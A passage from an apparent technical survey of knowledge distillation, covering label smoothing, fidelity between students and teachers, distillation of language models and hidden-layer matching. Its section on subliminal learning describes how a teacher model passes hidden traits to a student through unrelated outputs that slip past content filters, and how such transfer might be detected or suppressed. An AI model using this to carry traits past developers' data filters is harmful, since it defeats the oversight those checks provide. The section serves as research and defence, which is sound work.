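Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, argued that this softening accounts for at least half of the benefit. They trained a teacher for only one pass through CIFAR-100, which left it with an accuracy of 15.5%. It still raised a small student's accuracy from 68.4% to 70.7%, while a fully trained teacher of the same design raised it to 71.1%. This is limited evidence for their argument, because 15.5% is fifteen times what guessing would achieve on 100 classes, so even the poor teacher had learned something about which classes resemble each other. They also found that small networks could improve larger ones. Their stronger evidence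 is that an artificial teacher that always favored the correct class and contained no information about similarities worked about as well as a real one.

A more accurate teacher can produce a worse student when it is trained with label smoothing, so softness alone doesn't explain why soft targets help. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) reported this in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* On MNIST, a teacher trained with dropout had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. Training the teacher with label smoothing lowered its error rate to 0.59% but raised its student's to 0.91%. On CIFAR-10, students distilled from an ordinary teacher beat students trained with label smoothing at every temperature that Müller and colleagues tried.

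They traced the problem to the teacher's last hidden layer. A class's logit roughly measures how close an image's activations are to a template for that class. Label smoothing pushes those activations toward the template for the image's own class and makes them equally distant from all the others. The images of each class then form a tight cluster, and the teacher's outputs no longer distinguish a dog that looks like a cat from one that doesn't. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) disputes part of this, finding that a smoothed teacher's outputs still preserve the relations between whole classes. The two findings are compatible, because a teacher can represent that dogs generally resemble cats without representing which dogs resemble them most.

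*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) separated the two explanations by varying the amount of data. The researchers trained a teacher on all of CIFAR-100 and students of the same design on only part of it. The table shows the percentage accuracy of students trained on the labels, and by how many percentage points it changed with smoothed labels or the teacher's soft targets.

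| Share of training data | Labels alone | Label smoothing | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4 | +0.5 | +9.8 |
| 10% | 35.4 | +0.4 | +25.5 |
| 20% | 53.2 | +0.5 | +16.7 |
| 40% | 65.7 | +0.6 | +8.8 |
| 100% | 74.4 | +0.5 | +2.1 |

Label smoothing adds about half a point however much data there is, so it can't explain the large gains from distillation when data is scarce. In the rows with little data, the teacher has seen many images that the student hasn't, and its outputs pass on some of what it learned from them. In the last row, which is closer to the setting that Yuan and colleagues studied, distillation adds only 2 points, and softening could account for a fair share of that.

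The advantage of soft targets over label smoothing seems to depend on the network. Kim, Ji and colleagues used each network's own predictions from the previous pass through the data as its soft targets. On CIFAR-100, this reduced one network's error rate from 24.2% to 20.8%, barely better than the 20.9% from label smoothing. Another network's error rate fell from 20.1% to 18.7% with soft targets, but only to 19.8% with label smoothing. The two methods may also affect confidence differently. Label smoothing makes a network's predictions less certain, whereas *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing* (2023) reports that distillation can make them more certain.

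### Less noise in the targets

Hinton and colleagues also argued that soft targets help because they make the gradient vary less from one training example to the next. Suppose that 70% of photographs with a certain blurred shape show a dog and the rest show a cat, and that the student currently gives each class a probability of 0.5. At $T = 1$, the gradient on the dog logit is the student's probability for dog minus the target. With hard labels, the gradient is −0.5 when the label is dog and +0.5 when it is cat, which averages −0.2. If the target is instead the true probability, 0.7, the gradient is −0.2 for every one of these photographs.

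Menon and colleagues turned this idea into a theory in 2021, in *A statistical perspective on distillation*. The total variance of the training loss has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\ell) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(\ell \mid x)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid x]\big)$$

The first part comes from the randomness of the label for a given input $x$, and the second from the choice of inputs. Training on the true class probabilities removes the first part and leaves the second unchanged. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the teacher has to estimate them, and its errors bias the student. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) explains that the best teacher on this account is the one whose probabilities are closest to the true ones, which is not necessarily the most accurate teacher. This may partly explain why Cho and Hariharan got better students from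 teachers whose training they had stopped early.

The theory predicts that distillation will help most when data is scarce and may hurt when data is plentiful. Noise in the labels averages out over a large dataset, but the teacher's errors don't. Lanzillotta and colleagues saw this pattern when they took teachers trained on a large image collection and adapted only the last layer to new tasks. With 1,020 photographs of flowers, distillation raised the student's accuracy from 35.8% to 41.4%. With 75,750 photographs of food, it lowered the accuracy from 81.8% to 75.1%, because the teacher was right only 70.8% of the time. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) summarizes an analysis of linear regression with a similar result. A well-chosen teacher reduces the student's error when there are fewer examples than parameters, but no teacher can improve on the true targets when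 examples outnumber parameters.

The theory fits high temperatures less well. A clearly written 2 is a 2 with a probability close to 1, so its label contains almost no noise to remove. Soft targets at $T = 20$ are also much flatter than the true probabilities. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) says that Menon and colleagues left the temperature out of the student's loss without justification and didn't explain why a less noisy loss should make the student more accurate. It credits later work with partly explaining the gain in accuracy. Cross-entropy against the true probabilities sets an upper limit on the error rate, so reducing the cross-entropy tends to reduce the error rate.

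Müller and colleagues' results also show that a good teacher needs more than confidence that is right on average. On CIFAR-100, label smoothing reduced the typical gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy from 0.150 to 0.024. A network trained this way estimates well how often its top answer is correct, but its probabilities for the other classes may contain little that a student can use.

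### Several features for one class

In 2020, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li proposed another explanation, which applies best to ensembles. Suppose a network can recognize a car by its wheels or by its headlights. Once it has learned to use the wheels, it classifies nearly all the training images correctly, so the gradient becomes very small and the network may never learn to use the headlights. A second network with different starting weights may learn to use the headlights first. An ensemble of the two uses both. If the headlights in one photograph look a little like a cat's eyes, the ensemble will give "cat" a slightly higher probability, and a student can reproduce that only by learning to detect headlights as well.

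The speech experiment fits this account. The student was the same size as each of the ten networks in the ensemble but more accurate than a network trained on the labels. A single network could evidently represent most of what the ten had learned, but training on hard targets hadn't produced one that did. Lanzillotta and colleagues found more indirect support in image tasks, where the hidden activations of distilled students resembled the teacher's more closely than those of students trained on labels. In language tasks, the resemblance was often weaker with distillation than without it. Neither result tests the account directly, because similar activations don't show which features a student has learned.

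### Students that don't match their teachers

Explanations that rely on the teacher's information all suggest that a student with enough capacity should make nearly the same predictions as its teacher. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, found that it often doesn't. They measured fidelity mainly by agreement, the share of test images on which the two networks' top answers match. A small network trained on digits could copy a teacher of the same design with over 99% agreement. When they distilled a 56-layer network into another of the same design on CIFAR-100, agreement stayed below 80%, even after they added 50,000 synthetic images to the transfer set. Lack of capacity can't be the cause, because the student would match the teacher perfectly if it had the same weights.

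Two accurate networks agree on most inputs even if neither has learned from the other, so agreement is easy to misread. If one is right on 75% of inputs and the other on 95%, they must agree on at least 70%. Stanton and colleagues therefore also distilled control students from a different teacher by the same procedure and compared them with the original teacher. The control students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own student did, so anyone who reports fidelity should include such a control.

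Stanton and colleagues tested whether the transfer set caused the mismatch between students and teachers, and found that more or different images helped only slightly. The main problem was that students didn't match their teachers even on the images used for distillation. In a simplified experiment with a 20-layer network, agreement on the training images was 79.0% after 300 passes through the data and 83.3% after 5,000. A student that matches the teacher exists, but ordinary training doesn't find it from random weights. Stanton and colleagues showed this by starting the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. With 25% or less of the teacher's weights in the mixture, training still ended at a poor match, but with 37.5%, agreement rose to nearly 100%.

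Higher fidelity didn't always mean higher accuracy either. When the teacher was a single network with the same architecture as the student, extra synthetic images raised fidelity but lowered accuracy. The student had been more accurate than its teacher, which is only possible if the two disagree. With an ensemble of three networks as the teacher, fidelity and accuracy rose together, because a student that agrees with a much better teacher is usually right. Even so, students distilled from ensembles were more accurate but less faithful when the images were ones the teacher had trained on than when they were new to it.

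Lanzillotta and colleagues later found a strong positive correlation between fidelity and the gain from distillation across different amounts of data. This is consistent with the earlier result because, with little data, students trained on labels are far worse than the teacher, so copying the teacher more closely nearly always helps. An engineer who wants only an accurate student can accept some disagreement with the teacher, but accuracy isn't enough when the goal is to study the original network, because an accurate student may still disagree with it on a fifth of the inputs.

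A student can also take on properties of the teacher that the student's accuracy doesn't reflect. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) examined students that were no more accurate on ImageNet than an undistilled network (69.2% after ordinary distillation, compared with 70.0% without it). Images altered to fool the teacher fooled these students more often than they fooled the undistilled network.

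### Traits in unrelated outputs

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported a more surprising transfer in 2025, which they named subliminal learning. *Nature* published a version of their paper in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a student, a fresh copy of the original model, on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student named the teacher's animal more often than it had before training. The student saw only text sampled from the teacher, not the teacher's probabilities.

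Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from the same weights as their teacher. The idea is easiest to follow with squared error. Let both networks start at weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher take one small training step $\Delta$. For an input $x$, let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives that describes how each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs on $x$ then change by about $J\Delta$. The student, still at $\theta_0$, takes one gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Its step is

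$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\, J^\top J\,\Delta$$

and the inner product of this step with the teacher's is

$$\Delta^\top \Delta_S \approx \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never points against the teacher's step, and it points partly along it unless the teacher's step left the outputs on $x$ unchanged. If the teacher's step reduced the teacher's error on some task, the student's step will tend to reduce the student's error on that task too, even if $x$ is unrelated to the task. If the two networks start from different weights, their matrices differ and the inner product could be negative.

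To test this, Cloud and colleagues gave a digit classifier a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher on labeled digits using only its ten ordinary outputs. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned to match only the extra outputs, on images of random noise. It could classify digits afterwards, although its training included no digits, labels or ordinary outputs from the teacher. The extra outputs depend on the same hidden layers as the ordinary ones, so they change when the teacher learns to recognize digits. Copying them changes the student's hidden layers in a similar direction.

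The theorem covers only one small step, but real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the digit experiment 100 times with three extra outputs. The students averaged 55.3% accuracy, with individual runs between 26% and 76%. On 78% of the steps, the gradient for matching the extra outputs pointed partly in the direction that also improves digit recognition. The overlap was tiny, with an average cosine of 0.0075 (a cosine of 1 would mean the same direction). When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping component from every step, accuracy fell to 10.1%, the level expected from guessing, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before, which shows that the overlap was causing the transfer.

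Shared starting weights are enough for the effect, but not all of them need to be shared. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) gave the student new random weights in one part of the digit network at a time. New weights in the hidden layers weakened the transfer, but enough extra outputs restored it. Transfer also occurred when the student had a different architecture, as long as the final matrices that compute the outputs matched the teacher's starting ones. New weights in the matrix for the ten digits removed the effect entirely. The student never trains that matrix, so the matrix can produce the right digits from the hidden layer only if its starting values suit what the student has learned.

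Starting a student from the teacher's initial weights doesn't make it agree with the teacher more often. Stanton and colleagues found 77.1% agreement on test images when the student started from those weights and 77.2% when it started from new ones. An agreement score therefore can't be used to detect the greater exposure to subliminal learning that comes with shared starting weights.

The evidence on language models is less consistent. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found no transfer of animal preferences between models from two families, OLMo and Qwen. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between different models, using many more training runs and smaller models (Pythia, with 160 million parameters). When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of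 students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different initial weights and had seen their training data in a different order, this happened in 19% of runs, with a median increase of 0.8 points. In these models, using a teacher with different initial weights therefore makes the effect much weaker but doesn't prevent it.

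Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, but in only 13% with no system prompt, against 9% before training. Tang and colleagues then produced the effect in Pythia by training all the weights without LoRA, so LoRA isn't essential. Because the effect can depend on the prompt, a test with the wrong prompt could miss a trait that the student has acquired.

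### What this means for filtering the transfer set

Deleting every example that mentions an unwanted trait is not enough to make a transfer set safe. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. A filter that checks each list separately would find nothing wrong with these new lists, but in Pythia they still transferred 40–92% as much of the preference as the teacher's own. In larger OLMo models they transferred only 5–36% as much, so the order of the numbers, or their relation to the prompt, must matter more there.

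Soft targets can also pass on the trait because the teacher assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary, including words that never appear in the text. When Tang and colleagues removed 43 tokens for animal names from the loss, the transfer fell greatly, but some remained if the teacher and student came from the same model. The remaining transfer may have come from other words related to the animal.

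Changes to the data can work better than filters. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) looked for places where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different tokens. These made up about 5–18% of the data, and leaving them out of the loss removed most of the transfer, but finding them requires other teachers for comparison. Paraphrasing the prompts or mixing data from several teachers was also usually enough to suppress the effect. Kitkana and Arora instead held the student close to its original outputs early in training, which reduced digit accuracy only from 55% to 49%.

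Because no filter is reliable, the student needs testing too. The best comparison is a control student trained in the same way on outputs the same teacher produced before acquiring the trait. The tests should also cover related traits, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often gain preferences similar to the teacher's, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own. Testing the teacher is a poor substitute because, in Tang and colleagues' experiments, teachers with about equally strong preferences passed them on to very different degrees, depending on where the preference had appeared in their training documents.

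All of these tests require some idea of what to look for. Researchers have begun to search the change in the student's weights instead. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies acquired traits without using the training data, by comparing the LoRA update with directions that represent particular words in the original model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes training on several unrelated datasets from the same teacher and averaging the updates, so that dataset-specific changes cancel out and a shared trait remains. This works only if the teacher encodes the trait in the same direction in every dataset, which an engineer can't check without already knowing the trait.

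## Distilling a language model from its outputs

A language model predicts the next token at every position in a text, so the 2015 method applies once per position. The teacher and the student receive the same text, the loss compares their two distributions at each position, and training minimizes the average loss. The main difference is scale, since each soft target often has more than 100,000 probabilities and the transfer set may contain billions of positions.

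Engineers can train the student on the teacher's probabilities (all of them or only the largest), on text the teacher writes, or on the teacher's scores for text the student writes. Probabilities give the student the most information per token. When the teacher is available only through a service that returns answers, engineers have to train on its text. Training on scores for the student's own text, called on-policy distillation, prepares the student for the situations it will meet in use.

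### How many probabilities to store

An engineer can run the teacher alongside the student or run it once and store its outputs, which saves a lot of computation. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, trained students 1.7 to 2.6 times faster from stored targets than with the teacher running. But complete distributions take up too much space. Peng, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-training Distillation for Large Language Models*, calculated that storing them for 100 billion tokens of text, with a vocabulary of about 150,000, would take 58.6 petabytes. They kept only the most probable tokens at each position, enough to cover 95% of the probability and at most 100, which took about 15 terabytes. Guigon, Dixon and Sander (2026), in *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training*, describe keeping the top $k = 128$ tokens as a standard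 choice for a vocabulary of about 256,000.

Keeping only the top $k$ probabilities biases the student. Suppose the teacher gives its three most likely tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and spreads the other 0.2 over thousands of tokens. With $k = 3$, the stored probabilities add up to 0.8. Anshumann and colleagues show that the gradient on each of the student's logits is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = s\,q_i - p_i$$

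where $s$ is the stored total, $q_i$ is the student's probability, and $p_i$ is the teacher's, or zero if the engineer dropped that token. The gradient vanishes when $q_i = p_i/s$, so the student moves toward 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125 for the top three tokens and zero for the rest. It becomes overconfident and learns to treat thousands of possible words as impossible.

In Anshumann and colleagues' tests, a student with 300 million parameters had a loss of 2.81 after ordinary training and 2.75 when it learned from a larger teacher's full distribution. With only the teacher's top 12 probabilities, its loss was 2.87, worse than with no teacher. The loss was 2.80 with the top 50 and 2.76 with the top 300. Busbridge and colleagues likewise found that keeping the top 128 raised the loss by 0.11.

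Peng and colleagues reported instead that the choice of $k$ made little difference, and that even $k = 1$ helped. But they measured benchmark scores after fine-tuning the students to follow instructions, and those scores may not reveal the damage from truncation. For one of Anshumann and colleagues' larger students, learning from the top 12 probabilities raised the loss from 2.37 to 2.50 but also raised the average benchmark score from 55.6 to 56.6. Truncation therefore matters most when someone will use the student's probabilities themselves, for example to study how closely the student matches its teacher.

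Two remedies work well. If the top 128 are already on disk, the engineer can add the next-token loss with a weight of 0.3, which brought Busbridge and colleagues' students to within 0.01 of those trained on full distributions. For a new dataset, random sampling is better. Anshumann and colleagues drew tokens repeatedly from the teacher's distribution at each position and used their frequencies as the target. On average these frequencies equal the teacher's probabilities, so rare tokens are weighted correctly over the whole dataset. With about 12 distinct tokens per position, the student's loss was 2.75, the same as with the full distribution. The gradient was 4° from the full-distribution gradient, compared with 58° for the top 12 and 30° for the top 300.

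### When distilling beats ordinary training

The computation spent on distillation could instead go toward training the student on more text. To compare the two, Busbridge and colleagues fitted a formula, their distillation scaling law, to 697 distillation runs. In some runs they fixed the teacher and varied the student's size and the amount of text it learned from, keeping computation constant. In others they fixed the student and varied the teacher in the same way. All the students learned from the teacher's full distributions at $T = 1$, without the ordinary next-token loss.

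Like the simplified version given earlier for much stronger teachers, the formula adds a penalty for imperfect imitation to the teacher's loss. Here the penalty also depends on how the teacher's loss compares with the loss the student would reach through ordinary training. If the teacher's loss is clearly higher, the student imitates the teacher almost perfectly and ends up about as good. The formula predicts the measured losses to within about 1%.

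Whether distillation is worthwhile depends mostly on how much of the teacher's computation counts toward the budget. Training a network on a token takes about three times as much computation as running it on that token, so running a teacher three times the student's size roughly doubles the computation needed for training. If none of the teacher's computation counts, distillation gives a better student than ordinary training up to a certain amount of text or computation, which grows with the student's size. Beyond that point ordinary training does at least as well, because it isn't limited by the teacher's errors. If the budget must cover training a teacher for a single student, ordinary training always gives a better student. Distillation therefore makes sense when a suitable teacher already exists, or when a new one will have several students or some other use.

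The law predicts loss on text similar to the training data, but it is less reliable for other measures. Lu and Liu (*Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, 2026) trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, using 24 different teachers. On text like the training data, the gains followed a single trend as the teacher's loss fell. The gains in benchmark accuracy were less regular. A teacher of the student's size, trained on 300 billion tokens, raised benchmark accuracy by 4.3%, while an 8-billion-parameter teacher trained on the same amount of text raised it by 2.8%. Even a teacher with 0.7 billion parameters, trained on less text than the student, raised it by 1.3% when its targets had a weight of only 0.2.

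Lu and Liu also found that mixing in the ordinary loss generally beat pure distillation, and Peng and colleagues got their best result from a fixed mix with 10% ordinary loss. Busbridge and colleagues recommend using soft targets alone, which is a reasonable default with a strong teacher and full distributions, but a small share of ordinary loss is worth trying.

### Training on text the teacher wrote

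It is often simpler to have the teacher answer a set of prompts and then train the student on the answers as ordinary text. Each token the teacher chose becomes a hard target. Because the teacher samples tokens from its own distribution, these targets push the student, on average over many answers, toward the same probabilities as soft targets would, but with more noise. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), DeepSeek made the R1-Distill models this way, training small Qwen and Llama models on reasoning written by its R1 model.

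The method works well at first, but further gains require much more training data. In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 60% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after training on answers to 400,000 prompts. Its score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so the researchers estimated that it would need about 2 million to reach 70%.

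An engineer who can only query the teacher for text has few alternatives. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) notes that many commercial services withhold logits. Without them, the engineer can't use exact soft targets or the usual form of on-policy distillation, which requires the teacher's probabilities for the student's words. If the service will continue a given passage, the engineer could estimate these probabilities, but would have to sample the next token many times at each position.

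Some services also hide the reasoning that the teacher writes before its answer. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) works around this by asking the teacher to write a brief solution and then expand it. The student learns from an explanation that the teacher wrote for readers, which may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer.

Training on the teacher's text has another drawback, even with full access to the teacher. The student is only trained to continue passages that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. After an early mistake that the teacher would never make, the student is in a situation its training didn't cover, so it is likely to make more mistakes. The problem is worst in long answers. On-policy distillation addresses this by training on text the student wrote, usually with a different version of the KL divergence.

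### Forward and reverse KL

The KL divergence changes when the two distributions swap places:

$$\text{forward: } \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_i q_i \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Standard distillation uses the forward KL divergence, which weights each token by the teacher's probability $p_i$. It heavily penalizes a student that gives a low probability to a token with a high probability under the teacher. The reverse KL divergence weights each token by the student's probability $q_i$, so it mainly penalizes a student that gives a high probability to a token with a low probability under the teacher. The choice between them only matters if the student can't match the teacher exactly.

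Suppose the teacher usually completes "She moved to" with either "New York" or "Los Angeles", but the student can only choose each word independently of the other. The table shows the student's best possible distribution under each divergence.

| Continuation | Teacher | Student, forward KL | Student, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.962 |
| Los Angeles | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.0004 |
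| New Angeles | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.019 |
| Los York | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.019 |

Under forward KL, the student still names both cities, but 48% of the time it names a place that doesn't exist. Under reverse KL, it nearly always names a real city, but almost never Los Angeles. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) calls the first behavior "mode-covering" and the second "mode-seeking", where a mode is a peak in the distribution. A real student takes earlier words into account, but a small one may similarly fail to capture more complicated dependencies.

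For general training on text, the evidence favors forward KL. When Busbridge and colleagues distilled a 1.82-billion-parameter model into a 546-million-parameter one, the student's loss was 2.42 with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL. This is expected, because real text can continue in many ways, and the loss rises for each continuation that the student has stopped treating as likely. A mathematics problem needs only one sound solution, so losing the others may do little harm.

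### Scoring text the student wrote

In the version of on-policy distillation that Thinking Machines Lab describes, each round of training goes as follows:

1. The student writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The teacher reads each answer and computes the probability that it would have given to each of the student's tokens. This takes a single pass, since the teacher doesn't write anything.
3. For each token, the engineer subtracts the logarithm of the teacher's probability from that of the student's. The result is the token's penalty.
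4. A training step makes tokens with high penalties less probable and tokens with negative penalties more probable.
5. The updated student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the penalty is $\ln(0.5/0.05)$, or 2.3. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the penalty is −0.47. The average penalty over the tokens the student might choose at a position, weighted by the student's probabilities, equals the reverse KL.

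The method resembles reinforcement learning in that the model learns from its own answers, but it scores every token, whereas reinforcement learning usually gives a single reward for a whole answer. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's examples, a student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and doesn't account for melting. The teacher's probabilities penalize the tokens that begin the misleading phrases, but not the wrong final answer, because it follows from what the student has already written.

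On-policy distillation can save a lot of computation. Thinking Machines Lab quotes results from the technical report on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, where a student that had already learned from its teacher's text scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. These figures leave out the computation used to train the teacher. In their own experiment, the lab's researchers used on-policy distillation with about 77,000 prompts to raise the student that had scored 60% to 70%. They estimate that reaching 70% with more of the teacher's text would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation, but this relies on their extrapolation to 2 million prompts.

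On-policy distillation can also restore abilities that other training has damaged. In one experiment, training a model on a mix of company documents and chat raised its score on questions about the documents from 18% to 36%, but lowered its score for following instructions from 85% to 79%. After the model was distilled from its original version on ordinary chat prompts, its score for following instructions recovered to 83% and its score on the documents rose to 41%.

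Each training step still takes more compute than one that uses stored targets, because the student has to write the text first. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) gives this as a reason to avoid the method. The student also has to be fairly good already, since it gets no scores for solutions it never attempts. Engineers therefore usually train it on a teacher's text first. Wu, Han and Cai found in *Lightning OPD* that both stages should use the same teacher, because using two different teachers biases the gradient.

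*Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) reports that the teacher's supervision also becomes less reliable further into a long answer, when the student's text may no longer resemble anything the teacher would write.

Scoring only the token that the student chose makes the gradient noisy. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes two alternatives, which compare the teacher and student over the student's $k$ most probable tokens or over the whole vocabulary. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses the first, with $k = 16$. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek chose the whole vocabulary for its V4 models because single-token scores often made training unstable. Its engineers save the teacher's last hidden state at each position instead of the probabilities, which would take much more space, and multiply it by the teacher's final matrix when they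 need the logits. This method requires access to the teacher's weights.

### How current models use distillation

Laboratories still use large teachers to train smaller models. A July 2026 Hugging Face survey of technical reports gives Google's Gemma 3 and the smaller Qwen3 models as examples. Gemma 3 learns from a large teacher that already follows instructions, and the smaller Qwen3 models learn on-policy from a larger Qwen3 model.

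Distillation has a newer use in combining several specialist models into one. A model that learns mathematics, programming and other skills in turn through reinforcement learning tends to lose some of the earlier ones. DeepSeek therefore trained separate experts for V4 and distilled more than ten of them into one student, using reverse KL on the student's own text. Hugging Face reports that Xiaomi used the same approach for MiMo-V2-Flash, as did NVIDIA for Nemotron 3 Ultra. The teachers are usually the same size as the student and start from the same base model. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests that full distributions may matter more with many specialist teachers than with a single teacher and short answers, because the student has to preserve each specialist's information about alternative tokens.

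In other cases the teacher is a version of the student itself. GLM-5 learns from its own earlier checkpoints to recover skills it lost during later training. To train its programming model Composer 2.5, the company Cursor adds a hint about the desired behavior to the prompt, records the model's predictions, and trains the model to match them without the hint.

Giving a model extra information doesn't always make it a better teacher for itself. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) tested five models that reason at length before answering. They used each model as its own teacher, giving the teacher extra information such as the solution to a mathematics problem. Distillation lowered the students' accuracy on competition problems by up to 17% of its original value.

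## Matching the teacher's hidden layers

A student can learn to reproduce some of the teacher's intermediate activations as well as its outputs. Engineers mostly use this hidden-layer matching because they hope the more detailed guidance will make the student more accurate.

### FitNets and the regressor

Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, introduced the method to train students that were thinner than their teachers (with fewer units per layer) but deeper. Such networks were hard to train at the time, even with soft targets. The procedure is as follows:

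1. Choose one hidden layer in the teacher and one in the student, normally the middle layer of each.
2. Attach a small extra module, the regressor, to the student's layer. Its output has the same size as the teacher's layer.
3. Train the regressor, and the student's layers up to the chosen one, so that the regressor's output matches the teacher's activations.
4. Discard the regressor and train the whole student by ordinary distillation, with labels and soft targets.

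The loss in step 3 is half the squared distance between the two sets of activations:

$$L_{\text{hint}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert h_T(x) - r\big(h_S(x)\big) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $h_T(x)$ and $h_S(x)$ are the teacher's and student's activations for input $x$, and $r$ is the regressor. Romero and colleagues advised against choosing a late student layer because that constrains more of the student.

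In an image network, the regressor can become larger than the student. Suppose the student's layer has 100 channels at each of 10 × 10 positions, and the teacher's layer has 100 channels at each of 8 × 8 positions. A regressor that connects every value in the student's layer to every value in the teacher's would need 64 million weights. Romero and colleagues used a convolution, which applies the same small set of weights at every position and needs only 90,000 here.

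In FitNets, the student for CIFAR-10 had about 2.5 million parameters, compared with the teacher's 9 million, and was more accurate (91.6% against 90.2%). On CIFAR-100 the student reached 65.0% and the teacher 63.5%. The teacher's activations were a better target for the student's middle layer than the correct labels. In several versions that used labels there, the student failed to learn at all, and a version with label targets at every layer reached only 88.2% on CIFAR-10. But much of the benefit of matching the teacher's activations came from making a 19-layer network trainable, and later architectures have largely solved that problem in other ways.

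Because of the regressor, a low loss shows only that the teacher's activations can be computed from the student's, not that the two are alike. Suppose the teacher represents "fur" with an activation of 10 and the student with one of 0.1. A regressor that multiplies by 100 removes the error, but the student's later layers still receive the weak signal. A regressor with its own non-linear layer can even compute a feature that the student hasn't computed. A linear regressor can't do that, but it may be unable to match the teacher however well the student trains. If the student's layer has 640 dimensions and the teacher's has 2,560, the regressor's outputs can vary in at most 640 directions.

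Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OPMD*, tested whether a student can use activations that closely match its own. They worked in the opposite direction, converting the teacher's activations to the student's width and patching them into the student. The patch could severely disrupt the student's text when they had trained the converter to minimize squared error, but it raised the student's accuracy on competition mathematics at a range of depths when they had trained the converter on the student's final predictions instead. Activations can evidently be close to the student's by squared error and still be of little use to later layers.

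### Comparisons that need no regressor

Another way to deal with unequal widths is to compare something whose dimensions don't depend on width. In 2017 Sergey Zagoruyko and Nikos Komodakis did this for image networks with attention maps. At each position in a layer, they summed the squared activations of all the channels, which produces a map of where in the image the layer responds most strongly. They scaled both networks' maps to the same overall magnitude and trained the student to match the teacher's. Summing lets them compare layers with different numbers of channels, but it discards information about which channels were active.

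In a transformer, engineers can compare each head's attention scores directly, since their number depends only on the length of the text (20 × 20 for a text of 20 tokens). TinyBERT (2020), a compressed version of the language model BERT, learned to match both these scores and the hidden states, using a learned linear map to convert the hidden states. The teacher and student need the same number of heads, because the method pairs heads by position, whether or not they do the same job. Engineers still use this combination. *GoiBERT* (2026), which describes compact models for Vietnamese, matches attention and converts each student layer from 384 to 768 dimensions with a separate linear map.

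Attention patterns show where a head reads from, but not what it copies. MiniLM, also from 2020, therefore added a comparison of the value vectors. If the rows of $V$ are a head's value vectors for the $n$ tokens of a text, and $d$ is their width, the relation matrix is

$$R = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{VV^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

with the softmax applied to each row. Each entry measures how similar one token's value vector is to another's, relative to the rest. $R$ is $n \times n$ for any $d$, so the student can match it directly. A second version applied the same formula to the queries and keys. It also joined the vectors of all the heads and divided them again into an equal number of groups in both networks, so that even the number of heads no longer had to agree.

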